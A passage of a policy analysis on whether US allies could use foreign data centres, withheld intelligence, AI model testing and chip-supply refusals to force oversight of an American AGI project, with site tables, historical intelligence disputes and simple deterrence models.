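| CoreWeave Norway | Operating | 42 MW; 51,000 H100-equivalents | CoreWeave (American) | Possibly OpenAI |
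| Narvik, Norway | Under construction | 92 MW and 265,000 expected by the end of 2026 | Probably Nscale (British) | Probably Microsoft |
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | Under construction | 200 MW and 253,000 expected in December 2026 | Probably G42 (Emirati) | OpenAI |
| Stargate UAE, remaining buildings | Planned | Would bring the total to 1,000 MW and 2 million, perhaps in January 2028 | Probably G42 | OpenAI |
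| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | Announced | Up to 4,000 MW more | Not known | Not known |
| Stargate UK | On hold | Not known | Nscale owns the site | OpenAI, under the original plan |

Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site in the world, has nearly 30 times as much compute as the operating site in Norway.

Stargate UAE is the most important foreign project. G42 is paying for it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to The Decoder. The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, controls G42, so the state has influence over the owner as well as the territory. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in exchange for American chips, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

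The opening date of the first buildings is uncertain. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said in May that the first advanced chips had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). But Epoch AI's December opening date is a projection, because its latest satellite image dates from November 2025.

American companies have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE since 2023, but generally not to send them to Norway or Britain. The US government keeps individual licences confidential, but Epoch AI cites reports of an agreement that would let G42 or Oracle acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. If these were B300s, they would equal about 253,000 H100s (converted using Globaia's 2026 copy of Epoch AI's data), just enough for the first two buildings. The other 800 MW would need chips from later years, which Washington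 could stop if the UAE refused to cooperate.

In Norway, CoreWeave rents its building from a local company, Bulk Infrastructure, but owns the chips inside. If the Norwegian government ordered a shutdown and the US government ordered CoreWeave to keep running, the company would probably have to obey Norway at the site, since Norwegian police could enter the building and American officials could not.

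OpenAI had also planned to use Narvik, where Nscale announced a 230 MW site with 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. But a week after OpenAI put its British project on hold, Nscale said that Microsoft would rent Narvik capacity originally meant for OpenAI, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*. Neither Britain nor Norway had refused anything. A developer that can drop two countries within about a week does not seem to depend much on either, at least before it has installed anything there.

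These sites are also small compared with OpenAI's total compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that its compute had been growing about fourfold a year. If its compute quadrupled again in 2026, the first two Emirati buildings would supply less than 4 per cent of it, and the Norwegian site less than 1 per cent even if OpenAI used the whole site. If its compute quadrupled once more in 2027, the full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would supply about 7 per cent.

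### What a host could do

A host has five main ways to refuse. Laws differ between countries, and the speeds below are rough estimates.

| Measure | Usual legal power | Speed | Loss to the host | Loss to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse permits | Planning and grid-connection rules | Immediate for new sites; no effect on running ones | Investment, jobs and tax | Time spent finding another site |
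| Limit electricity | Grid rules, emergency powers or state ownership of the supplier | Minutes to days after an order | Electricity sales and local AI services | Part or all of the site's compute |
| Require inspection | Permit conditions or a new law | Months or years to write the rules | Some investors may go elsewhere | Staff time and possible exposure of secrets |
| Order a shutdown | Emergency or national-security law | Hours to days, unless a court suspends the order | Investment, local services and perhaps compensation | All the site's compute |
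| Seize equipment | Expropriation or emergency law | Days to take it; years of litigation | Compensation, American retaliation and future chips | The chips, and perhaps copies of its models |

The Emirati government could act fastest. State-backed bodies plan power generation, transmission and much of the demand together, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). They could stop supplying power to the campus, or Sheikh Tahnoun could tell G42 to switch it off.

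But the UAE would lose a lot by doing so. At full load, the first gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do now, and two state-backed companies are building a $980 million gas plant to supply data centres. If the campus closed, much of that plant's output would need another buyer. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the first phase could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models, so a shutdown would also affect local users. The ambassador said in May that the UAE was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging. The UAE is therefore unlikely to refuse unless something important changes.

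Norway and Britain would find it harder to shut down a private company's site quickly, because the owner could ask a court to suspend the order. Both countries have also signed up to European human-rights rules that protect property, and Norway's constitution requires full compensation for expropriation. Still, the Dutch freeze on Nexperia's assets shows that a European government can act fast against a technology company.

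Cutting the power may not stop a site immediately either. Satellite images of Narvik show backup generators being installed beside the first building. These could keep at least some of the chips running while the developer moved its work elsewhere.

The host would gain little from seizing the chips. It would need engineers to run them, Nvidia's software updates and replacements for failed parts, all of which Washington could try to block. Copies of a developer's models could be worth more than the hardware if the host could decrypt them. A developer that feared this would have a good reason to keep its most capable models in the United States even before any dispute began.

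Inspection is the closest of these measures to oversight. Inspectors could count the chips and measure their power use, but they would need the developer's help to find out which model the chips were training and what it could do. The developer could also move the work it least wanted them to see. According to Tech Policy Press, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers of rules that aim to keep non-European providers away from sensitive work. These rules would protect European data and services, but they would not let Europeans inspect a model that an American company trains for its own use.

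### Why a data centre gives less leverage than an air base

A trained AI model is easy to move. It consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it has learned. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, and a connection of ten gigabits per second could copy that in under half an hour. Developers restrict such connections to prevent theft, so a real transfer might be slower. But if the developer already has a copy at home, it would still have the model after a shutdown abroad, without transferring anything.

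The work done in data centres, such as answering users' questions, can also move to another country. Users in the Gulf might wait slightly longer for answers from Europe or America, and some customers need to keep their data in their own country. Neither problem would prevent an American company from developing AGI. In May 2026, by contrast, American aircraft coming from the west had almost no way to reach the Gulf without using Saudi or Kuwaiti airspace.

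Developers also rent most of their compute from large cloud companies, which can give them priority over other customers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If Microsoft lost a site in Norway, it could serve an important developer from another site and make less valuable customers wait.

In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, providing a rough test of what happens when foreign data centres suddenly fail. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September, and local customers clearly suffered. There is no good evidence that the damage slowed American model development, but these sites may not have been doing any of it.

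The attacks also led the UAE to reconsider its plans. It is likely to spread the rest of the campus over several sites and may put some buildings underground. The UAE would still control all of them, but The National points out that splitting chips between sites can make large training runs less efficient. The campus would then be easier to defend but less useful to a developer that wanted one very large cluster, so the UAE would gain less leverage from hosting it.

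### Why a large site could still be hard to replace

A developer can move its work only if it has spare chips and electricity somewhere else. American companies were short of both in 2026, and Epoch AI reported in May that the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30 per cent that year. If a host closed the data centre and kept the chips, the developer would have to buy or rent replacements in that market.

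Electricity may be the larger problem if the developer gets its chips back. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled what makes a country attractive for data centres and found that how quickly a site gets power matters more than the price of power or tax breaks. A one-year delay would cost a typical 100 MW American site more than $500 million over its life. If the loss grows in proportion to size, a one-gigawatt site would lose more than $5 billion. The United States and the UAE ranked highest, so a developer forced out of Abu Dhabi would struggle to find another foreign host that could connect it as fast.

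The National reports that about 2,300 GW of projects are waiting to connect to the American grid. That figure overstates the shortage, because most of the queue is proposed power plants and batteries, and developers abandon many of these. Local opposition is also an obstacle. Lordstown in Ohio, where OpenAI has a site, has banned future data centres, and residents have opposed another OpenAI project in Michigan, according to Epoch AI.

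Despite the shortages, American companies have found large amounts of compute quickly when they paid enough. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has more compute than Epoch AI expects the first two Emirati buildings to have. A developer that lost those buildings might make a similar deal, although few owners of data centres that size may be willing to give them up.

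### A developer with 15 per cent of its compute in one country

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, 15 of them in a single host state. This is about twice the share that the full first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi might give OpenAI in early 2028, so the example is generous to the host. It rests on these assumptions:

- The host shuts down all 15 units without warning and never restores them.
- The developer has 5 units of spare capacity at its other sites.
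- Its other sites keep growing as planned, either fourfold a year, at OpenAI's recent pace, or 2.5-fold.
- The foreign site would have grown at the same rate as the others.
- A replacement site takes 18 to 24 months to build, in line with Epoch AI's estimates for Stargate UAE and for the largest sites generally.

On the first day, the developer falls to 85 units, then recovers to 90 by using its spare capacity. It returns to 100 units after about one month with fourfold growth elsewhere, or about six weeks with 2.5-fold growth.

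It would still be behind its original plan, which had assumed growth at the foreign site too. If it loses a share s of its compute and the rest grows by a factor of g each year, then, ignoring the spare capacity, the delay is:

**months of delay = 12 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ ln g**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The delay stays the same as long as the growth continues and the developer doesn't replace the lost site.

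| Share of compute lost | Delay with fourfold growth | Delay with 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 months | 0.7 months |
| 15% | 1.4 months | 2.1 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 9 months |

Even if a host held half of a fast-growing developer's compute, its refusal would therefore set the developer back by less than a year. Many small hosts refusing together would not cause much delay either. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at about 5 per cent. A developer with that share of its own compute in Europe would lose two or three weeks if every European host refused.

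The result depends heavily on continued growth elsewhere. If shortages of chips and power stopped all expansion, the developer would stay at 90 units until its replacement site opened, at least 18 months later. Even with fast growth, it would be difficult to catch up with the original plan. At fourfold growth, the foreign site would have reached 120 units after 18 months, more than the developer's entire starting capacity.

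A badly timed shutdown could also do more damage than these averages suggest. Suppose the 15 units form a single cluster training the developer's most advanced model, and the developer's next largest cluster has 10 units. A run that needs 100 days on the first cluster would need about 150 on the second, and the developer would have to stop other work to make room. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so it would probably not have to start again, provided it had sent a recent copy out of the country before the host cut the connection.

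## Withholding intelligence and safety testing

An intelligence service can withhold information by leaving it out of its next report, whereas a government needs legal powers to shut down a data centre. Several US partners seem to have withheld intelligence in late 2025, mostly because they did not want to help American forces kill people on suspected drug boats.

Much of the intelligence allies share is signals intelligence, which comes from intercepting communications and other electronic signals. The closest partnership is the Five Eyes of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Allies often have listening sites where the United States would otherwise have poor coverage. Much like air bases, these sites need the host's continuing consent.

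Some allies also supply technical expertise. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping users carry out cyberattacks.

### The drug-boat strikes

On 2 September 2025, the United States began bombing boats it accused of carrying drugs, according to WBUR's *What the U.S. loses when our allies stop sharing intelligence* (2025). Britain bases intelligence assets in its Caribbean territories and had for years helped the Americans find such boats. The US Coast Guard would then stop them, seize the drugs and detain the crews.

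Bertrand (2025), in *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*, reported for CNN on 11 November that Britain had stopped passing on this intelligence more than a month earlier. Her unnamed sources said that British officials thought the strikes were illegal and feared that American forces would use British intelligence to choose targets. Other partners set limits of their own:

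| Country | What it reportedly withheld | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Intelligence on suspected drug boats | Nobody on the record |
| Canada | Permission to use its intelligence for targeting; it kept working with the Coast Guard | A defence spokesperson said only that Canada's work was separate from the strikes |
| Colombia | All dealings between its law-enforcement intelligence and American security agencies while the strikes lasted | President Gustavo Petro, who announced the order |
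| Netherlands | Some intelligence, including on Russia; not tied to the boat strikes alone | The heads of both Dutch services |

Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the CNN report a "false story" without giving details, and said nothing had impeded Washington's ability to act (Psaledakis, Spetalnick and colleagues, *Rubio denies reporting that UK cut off intel sharing over boat strikes*, 2025). In December a Home Office minister, Lord Hanson, told the House of Lords that the British foreign secretary had also dismissed the reports, but he would not discuss intelligence in detail (Hansard, 2025). An earlier written answer avoided the question by saying that American operations were a matter for the United States (Parallel Parliament, *Caribbean*, 2025). When a peer asked early in 2026 whether the difficulties were over, another minister said he was not familiar with them (Westminster Brief).

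Britain probably did withhold something, despite these denials. Lord Beamish, who chairs parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, reminded the Lords in the same December exchange that British principles forbid sharing intelligence if it leads to extrajudicial killing. He also said, after a visit to Washington, that cooperation was as strong as ever. Both statements could be true if Britain withheld the positions of boats and kept sharing almost everything else.

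Britain kept helping the United States in other ways. In January 2026 it provided surveillance, ships and bases for the American seizure of a Russian-flagged tanker (Milligan and Wickham, 2026, *UK sees Russia tanker seizure as show of Europe's role*). British personnel also served on American warships in the Caribbean during the strikes, according to defence ministry records cited in *UK military personnel served on US warships in Caribbean during strikes* (Overton, 2026). Their presence does not show that they took part in the strikes, and Hanson told the Lords that Britain was not involved.

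Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* (2025) sets out the legal case for withholding intelligence. The Trump administration says it is in an armed conflict with the cartels. The article argues that drug trafficking is not armed violence and that the targeted groups do not appear to have organised armed forces, so human-rights law applies instead of the laws of war. Human-rights law allows a state to kill only as a last resort against an imminent threat, and the Coast Guard could stop suspected drug boats without killing anyone.

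A state that knowingly helps another commit an unlawful act is responsible for its help. After about 20 well-publicised strikes, a government that passed on a boat's position could hardly claim not to know what might happen to the crew. The article also argues that American assurances would probably not reduce the legal risk much. On that view, Canada's condition protected it less than a full suspension would have, especially since Canada could not easily check how the Americans used a report.

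### The Dutch services

The Dutch refusal is better documented but vaguer. An investigation summarised in DutchNews' *Security services still sharing data with US despite concerns* (2025) found that in April 2025 the two Dutch services had not scaled back their cooperation with the Americans. By October they had done so. Erik Akerboom, head of the civilian service, and Peter Reesink, head of the military one, said in a joint newspaper interview that they were sharing less with Washington and working more closely with European services. DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025) links their caution to what the two men described as Trump's increasingly autocratic course.

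Neither man said which reports his service had held back, and they made no demand that Washington could meet. They seem to have wanted to control how Dutch intelligence was used, not to change a particular American policy.

Himes and Castro (2025), two Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee, asked the director of national intelligence to assess the damage from the British, Colombian and Dutch restrictions. They argued that the United States would be less safe if its partners became unwilling to work with it. Their concern suggests that withholding intelligence can gain an ally some support in Congress, though both were in the minority party and could not make the administration change its policy.

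### Did the strikes change?

When the British story broke, the United States had acknowledged 19 strikes and 76 deaths, according to The Week's *UK, Colombia halt intel to US over boat attacks*. CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people* reported more than 70 strikes by October 2026. A strike on 30 November brought the death toll to at least 246, according to DNA India's *Six killed after US forces strike narco-trafficking vessel in Caribbean* (2026).

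The average pace of strikes fell from almost two a week before the story to about one a week over the following year, but there is no good evidence that missing intelligence caused the drop. American commanders kept saying that they had intelligence on each boat, so they either had other sources or needed less evidence than they claimed.

According to Just Security, Mexico opposed the American strikes and then announced an arrangement for its own navy to intercept boats near the two countries' coasts, so that the United States would not need to bomb them there. Offering Washington another way to stop the drugs, as Mexico did, can give an ally leverage even when a refusal would do little to hinder Washington.

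In September 2026 Rubio said the United States would seek the approval of its allies in the region for strikes, because working with them was the most effective method. CBS News reports that he also reserved the right to "still blow up ships if need be". His pledge shows that allied cooperation had some value to Washington, but he made it almost a year after Britain reportedly stopped sharing intelligence, and a few more strikes soon followed.

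### When Washington withholds intelligence

An ally that withholds intelligence risks losing the intelligence it receives in return. In August 1973 Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, lost patience with the British prime minister, Edward Heath. Britain had joined the European Economic Community that January, and Heath insisted on consulting its members about relations with Washington. In a telephone transcript published by the State Department, Kissinger complained to Nixon that the British had briefed other Europeans without telling the Americans first, and said he was therefore cutting Britain off from special intelligence.

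Kissinger ordered the CIA and other agencies to stop cooperating with their British counterparts, according to Air Mail's *The Real Special Relationship*. Robb, in *A strained partnership?*, argues that the two countries suspended the most "special" parts of their relationship and that American pressure worked on Heath, though less well on his successor, Harold Wilson. But Middle East Eye's *British diplomats probed Kissinger on possible use of force against Saudis* says the CIA and the National Security Agency, which collects signals intelligence, largely ignored the order. The thesis *A Most Divisive Year* also finds that cooperation between officials continued unabated.

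These accounts could be compatible if the agencies held back some material for a time but continued their joint work. Either way, the pressure did not make Heath cooperative right away. Two months later, during the Arab-Israeli war, he heavily restricted American spy flights from bases in Britain and Cyprus, and the dispute lasted until the summer of 1974, according to the University of Warwick.

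An allied leader could face the same difficulty as Kissinger. Intelligence officers lose sources when an exchange stops, and they can quietly ignore an order they think foolish. If a prime minister ordered the services to withhold intelligence in a dispute over AGI, they might keep sharing it.

The American cut-offs to Ukraine were more dangerous for the recipient. In March 2025 Washington openly paused intelligence sharing for a short time after a disastrous meeting between Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky. *Why this U.S. intel cutoff was different* (Lastovyria, 2026) describes the aim as forcing Ukraine to negotiate.

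In October 2026 Ukrainian officials suspected a second, undeclared pause in American intelligence sharing. In Miami, American negotiators had made comments that the Ukrainians took as a threat to stop sharing intelligence unless Ukraine stopped striking Russian refineries, according to Drozdiak, McBride and Krasnolutska in *Ukraine suspects US restricting intelligence sharing on Russian Attacks*. On 12 October five Russian missiles hit Kyiv before any siren sounded. Another attack in the next few days also came without the usual American warning. In an interview published on 18 October, Zelensky said that sharing had been interrupted and then restored (Reuters, *US resumes intelligence-sharing with Ukraine after pause, Zelenskiy says*, 2026). Missiles again arrived without warning that night.

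Washington denied restricting anything. Ukrainian and American sources quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *As Russian missiles slip through Kyiv's air defenses without warning* (2026) also said that nobody had decided to cut off intelligence before the first attack. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher, told the newspaper that thick high cloud or a technical failure can occasionally prevent satellites from detecting a launch. Three failures in a week, soon after an apparent threat, look suspicious but don't prove that anyone withheld the warnings.

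If the Pentagon deliberately withheld intelligence from Ukraine, this did not quickly achieve its purpose. Ukraine held its fire for a few days after Trump announced an energy ceasefire. But Military Times' *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv* (2026) reports that Ukraine resumed strikes on Russian energy sites on 14 October because Russia had kept attacking Ukraine's grid.

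An ally can expect to suffer more from an American intelligence cut-off than the United States would suffer from most allied ones. Missile warnings are useful only for the few minutes before impact, so Ukraine needs a new one for every launch, and Lastovyria writes that no other country can match the American satellites that detect launches. The United States could do without Britain's information about drug boats much more easily. New Zealand lost some of its American intelligence after it banned nuclear ships.

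### Intelligence that an AGI project would want

An American AGI project would probably want to know how close its rivals were, who was trying to steal or sabotage its models, and where smugglers were sending restricted chips. The table gives rough judgements of how much the project would depend on allies for each kind of intelligence.

| Intelligence | What allies could add | Could the United States replace it? | What allies would risk by withholding it |
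|---|---|---|---|
| Rival projects | Intercepts, human sources and knowledge of chipmakers' equipment | Mostly, using its own satellites, intercepts and agents, but not a unique allied source | Influence over how Washington judges the race |
| Threats to the project | Warnings of hackers and spies operating from or through their countries | Partly; it can monitor its own systems but may miss preparations abroad | A stolen model that criminals or hostile states could use against them |
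| Smuggled chips | Customs files, company records and searches of warehouses | Poorly, if the country the chips pass through refuses to help | More chips for projects that allies can influence even less |

Allied help would be hardest to replace in investigations of chip smuggling. Nvidia can tell Washington who bought a chip, but if the buyer resells it through a front company, the evidence may be in another country's customs files, and only that country's police can search warehouses there. Washington could reduce this dependence by requiring new chips to report their location, though that would not help with chips already sold.

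Withholding this intelligence could make AGI less safe. If smuggled chips strengthened a Chinese project, Washington would have more reason to hurry. If an ally didn't warn the United States about a planned theft of an American model, the thieves might get a dangerous system without any safeguards. The ally would be harming itself as well as the United States, so Washington could reasonably doubt that the ally would carry out the threat.

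Intelligence on rival projects is different because allies could do more for oversight by sharing it than by withholding it. Suppose Washington refuses to accept limits because it believes a Chinese project is six months behind. If an ally has good evidence that the gap is two years, slowing down is less risky than Washington thinks, and sharing that evidence might make a modest refusal of some other cooperation enough to change its mind. Without that evidence, American officials might assume the worst and speed up.

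This would only work if Washington trusted the ally's reporting. An ally openly campaigning for limits on AGI would have an obvious motive to play down the Chinese threat. American officials would want to see the evidence, which the ally might be reluctant to share for fear of exposing its source.

Allies could instead try to attach conditions to the intelligence they share, as Canada did. They might, for example, allow Washington to use a report to catch smugglers but not to justify faster AGI development. But they could not tell whether an American official had used it in a secret argument for speeding up. Britain had a similar problem verifying its conditions on bombing from Fairford, even though it could see the aircraft take off.

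### Testing models

American developers voluntarily let the UK AI Security Institute test their models, and British law does not require the institute's approval before a company releases a model. If the institute refused to test a model, the developer could release it anyway. The developer could also run the tests itself, hire private evaluators or ask the American government for help.

The developer would still lose some benefits of government testing. Government testers may find weaknesses that its own staff have missed, and they may have access to secret information about weapons or cyberattacks. A good result from an independent government body may also reassure customers. But losing these benefits would probably hurt a company racing to release a model much less than a delay of a few months. An allied government's refusal to test might even suit a developer that wanted less scrutiny.

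Britain would also lose the knowledge it gets from testing. Without access to a model, British officials would have to rely on the developer's published claims, leaks and whatever they could learn once it was released. Satellite photographs can show the size of a data centre and roughly how much power it might use, but not what the models inside it can do.

The institute could probably have more effect by testing a model and publishing an alarming result. Customers might hesitate to buy the model, members of Congress might ask questions, and other allied governments would have evidence to support a joint refusal. But the developer provides access voluntarily, so it could then withhold its next model. Britain would have to judge when a finding was serious enough to risk losing access.

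Knowledge matters so much here because an ally cannot punish a breach that it cannot see. Suppose the allies agree with Washington on a limit for the AGI project and threaten to refuse chips if the project exceeds it. Let G be what Washington gains by breaking the limit and L what it loses if the allies refuse. Let c be the chance that they detect a breach, and f the chance that they wrongly accuse a project that has complied. Breaking the limit is worth G − cL on average, while complying is worth −fL. Compliance is therefore the better choice only if:

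**(c − f) × L > G**

If G is 20, L is 50 and the allies never make false accusations, they have to detect more than 40 per cent of breaches. If they wrongly accuse a compliant project one time in ten, they have to detect more than half. If they are just as likely to accuse a compliant project as one that cheats, c − f is zero, and even an enormous penalty gives Washington no reason to comply.

Testing can raise c and lower f, but only for the models a developer hands over. A company that wants to sell a model has to release it eventually, which gives outsiders some chance to examine it. An AGI project run for the government might never release its best model. It could secretly use that model for weapons research or to build the next one, while the institute tested a weaker version meant for the public. To detect a breach in that case, testers would need access to the models the project uses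 internally and some way of knowing that they had seen all of them.

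## Whether refusals could enforce oversight of an American AGI project

No ally is known to have threatened to withhold chips, data centres, intelligence or testing unless the US government accepted oversight of an AGI project. Several researchers have proposed something close to this, but they disagree about what allies should ask for and how far allies should go to get it.

### What allies would demand and threaten

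One of the most concrete plans is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought. It describes a joint project led by the United States, intended partly to reduce the risk that one country uses AGI to set up a dictatorship. The founding members would be the Five Eyes countries, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model and what principles it must follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Any four of the eight allies could therefore block a major decision.

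If Washington preferred to go ahead alone, the allies could threaten to withhold chips and EUV machines or supply them to China instead. They could also ban their citizens from working on American AI projects and close their markets to American AI. Forethought suggests that these threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up little by sharing control. But Washington may not see a veto over deployment as a small concession. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that too many international bodies had advocated "burdensome regulations", according to WorldECR's *AI ‘Action Plan’ paves way for new controls on semiconductor subcomponents* (2025).

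The plan also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan would therefore have no founder's vote, even though its refusal would hurt American AI companies sooner than any other ally's.

A later post from Forethought proposes that allies start with a smaller demand, supplying chips as long as they can use the best American models. If Washington cut them off, the post says, they should be willing to turn to China. Later they would demand that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, be built to refuse orders to crush other countries. The first demand would let allies use American models but give them no say in how companies develop them, so it would not amount to oversight.

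*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori et al., 2025) is more pessimistic about what a single ally can do. It argues that middle powers have little chance of winning a race to superintelligence and, acting alone, are largely unable to make a superpower stop. A middle power might side with one superpower and hope that it wins, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". Even if that superpower won and kept control of its AI, the middle power would have no recourse if the superpower later violated its sovereignty.

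The same group then designed an agreement that middle powers could start without either superpower. Members would work to prevent superintelligence and accept verification. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from non-members. If a non-member's research became more dangerous, penalties would rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, a broad embargo and full economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

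This agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together have less than 10 per cent of the GDP and less than 3 per cent of the population. These states are the best placed to stop the supply of chips, but they would have to wait for many others to join, probably including a very populous one such as India.

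The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt work on superintelligence until developers can build it safely. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), treats the United States and China as essential parties and reserves economic sanctions for cases where weaker incentives fail. MIRI argues that the agreement could work without universal membership if its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing. But American companies own much of the world's cloud computing, so this argument does not show that allies could impose the agreement on the United States.

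Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises allies not to use their chokepoints as pressure at all, because this would invite a confrontation. It proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool models, computing and public purchasing so that they have a choice of suppliers. The American think tank IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical means of verification. Allies would need those means for any of the more forceful plans.

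### From a rule to a refusal

An enforceable rule has to be clear enough for outsiders to recognise a breach. Forethought would require permission for any training run above 10²⁷ calculations, and oversight to check that the run was not teaching the model to automate AI research. That threshold is precise, but a data centre the size of Colossus 2 could reach it in about three weeks, assuming an Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and training uses 40 per cent of that. Allies that reviewed the evidence every quarter might learn of a breach only after the run had ended. Better training methods could also produce a dangerous model with fewer calculations, so Forethought would let the joint project change the threshold.

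A rule that Washington must admit inspectors is cruder but easier to enforce, because the allies can show that inspectors were locked out without proving what any model can do. They would almost always detect a lockout and would rarely allege one falsely, so even a moderate penalty might deter it. But Washington could still admit the inspectors and show them the wrong models.

Someone must then decide that a breach has occurred. According to MIRI's *Summary*, its draft agreement has an article on resolving disputes. Amadori and co-authors would tie each type of breach to a countermeasure in advance, so that members act together. The voting rule would greatly affect how often they act. Suppose each of four allies has an 80 per cent chance of accepting the evidence, independently of the others. They would act 41 per cent of the time if all four had to agree, and 82 per cent of the time if three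 were enough. But an outvoted government might refuse to endanger its own security, whatever it had signed.

Even if the allies agree on the breach, they may not deter Washington. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, by Dylan, a former policy official at the UK AI Security Institute, draws on interviews with senior former American and Dutch officials about the export-control talks of 2022 to 2024. None of the Americans named possible Dutch retaliation as a reason for delaying the foreign direct product rule. They held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances. Those talks concerned Dutch sales to China, so the Netherlands had less reason to threaten American supplies than it might have in a dispute over AGI. Still, its control of ASML apparently did nothing by itself to deter Washington.

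Washington may also try to prevent allies from organising. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative. According to Brookings, the draft says members cannot also join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An allied pact to police an American AGI project would be an obvious target of such a rule, though it is unclear whether Washington sent the letter. Japan, South Korea and the European Union have joined Pax Silica, and the Stimson Center also lists the Netherlands as a signatory.

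The allies would also have to say what would end their refusal. If they might continue it after the inspectors returned, Washington would have little reason to let them back in. If they resumed full deliveries immediately, Washington could collect the chips and bar the inspectors again. At the recent growth rate of 2.6 times a year, three months of deliveries would enlarge American compute by 27 per cent. Delivering the chips in smaller batches, one after each inspection, would limit this gain but make it hard for companies to plan data centres.

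### If Washington bars the inspectors

Suppose Washington lets allied inspectors into its main AGI project and later bars them. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan consider stopping supplies until the inspectors return. Under the leverage test, this would work only if Washington lost more from the refusal, D, than it would give up by readmitting the inspectors, V − A.

One way to estimate D is to compare the compute the United States would lose with the compute it had planned to have during the decisive period. This is the time between the start of the refusal and the point at which the project no longer needs allied supplies, perhaps because it has built AGI:

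**D = missing compute ÷ planned compute, each added up over the decisive period**

The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

- American compute would have grown 2.6-fold a year, and inventories cover the first three months.
- If all four allies refuse, American factories still supply a tenth of the planned additions.
- If only South Korea refuses, Micron provides enough memory for a third of them.
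- If only the Netherlands refuses, it cuts off TSMC as well as American factories. Chip deliveries grow as planned for a year and then stay level.
- If supply returns, the planned additions resume, but nobody makes up the missed ones.

The figures for American factories and Micron are illustrative guesses. Japan has no row because its effect would depend on how long factories' stocks of each material lasted.

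| Who refuses, and for how long | D over 6 months | D over 12 months | D over 24 months | D over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, throughout | 0% | 0% | 8% | 32% |
| South Korea, throughout | 4% | 18% | 39% | 52% |
| All four, throughout | 6% | 24% | 53% | 70% |
| All four, supply returns after 12 months | 6% | 24% | 26% | 16% |
| All four, supply returns after 6 months | 6% | 11% | 8% | 5% |

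If Washington would sacrifice up to 20 per cent of its planned compute to keep inspectors out, a refusal by all four would work over a decisive period of a year or more, provided it lasted throughout. South Korea alone would need a longer period, and the Netherlands about three years. If Washington believed that inspections could make it lose the race with China, it might accept a loss of 60 per cent. Then only a refusal by all four for three years would be enough.

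No combination has much effect within six months. A long decisive period helps the allies only if they can keep supply stopped. Once supply resumes, the planned additions grow so fast that those missed during the stoppage soon become a small part of the total. Supply might resume because the United States has built a substitute or the allies have given in.

In this model, Taiwan alone would do as much damage as all four together, because most AI chips pass through its factories. The other three would still make the refusal harder to break, because a chip needs every stage of production and Washington would have to win back or replace every essential supplier. If Taiwan and South Korea each had a 50 per cent chance of holding out for a year, and their decisions were independent, there would be a 75 per cent chance that at least one held out. A joint refusal would also delay substitutes, since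 new factories in Arizona need Dutch machines and Japanese materials.

The table probably overstates the pressure on the AGI project, because it covers all American compute. In the earlier example, a project that could take chips from other users kept growing fourfold a year for up to about 20 months. If Washington cared only about the project, D could be close to zero for most of that time. The allies would then depend on banks, cloud companies and other customers to complain enough to make Washington give way.

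### Making the threat credible

The allies would also have to be willing to refuse. Suppose South Korea values the inspectors' return at 50 but, by refusing, would lose 20 in exports and 40 through American retaliation. Its losses would total 60, so it should not refuse alone even if it were certain to succeed. If a joint refusal halved the retaliation against South Korea, its losses would fall to 40, and refusing would make sense if the chance of success were above 80 per cent. If the allies also repaid half of its lost exports, that threshold would fall to 60 per cent.

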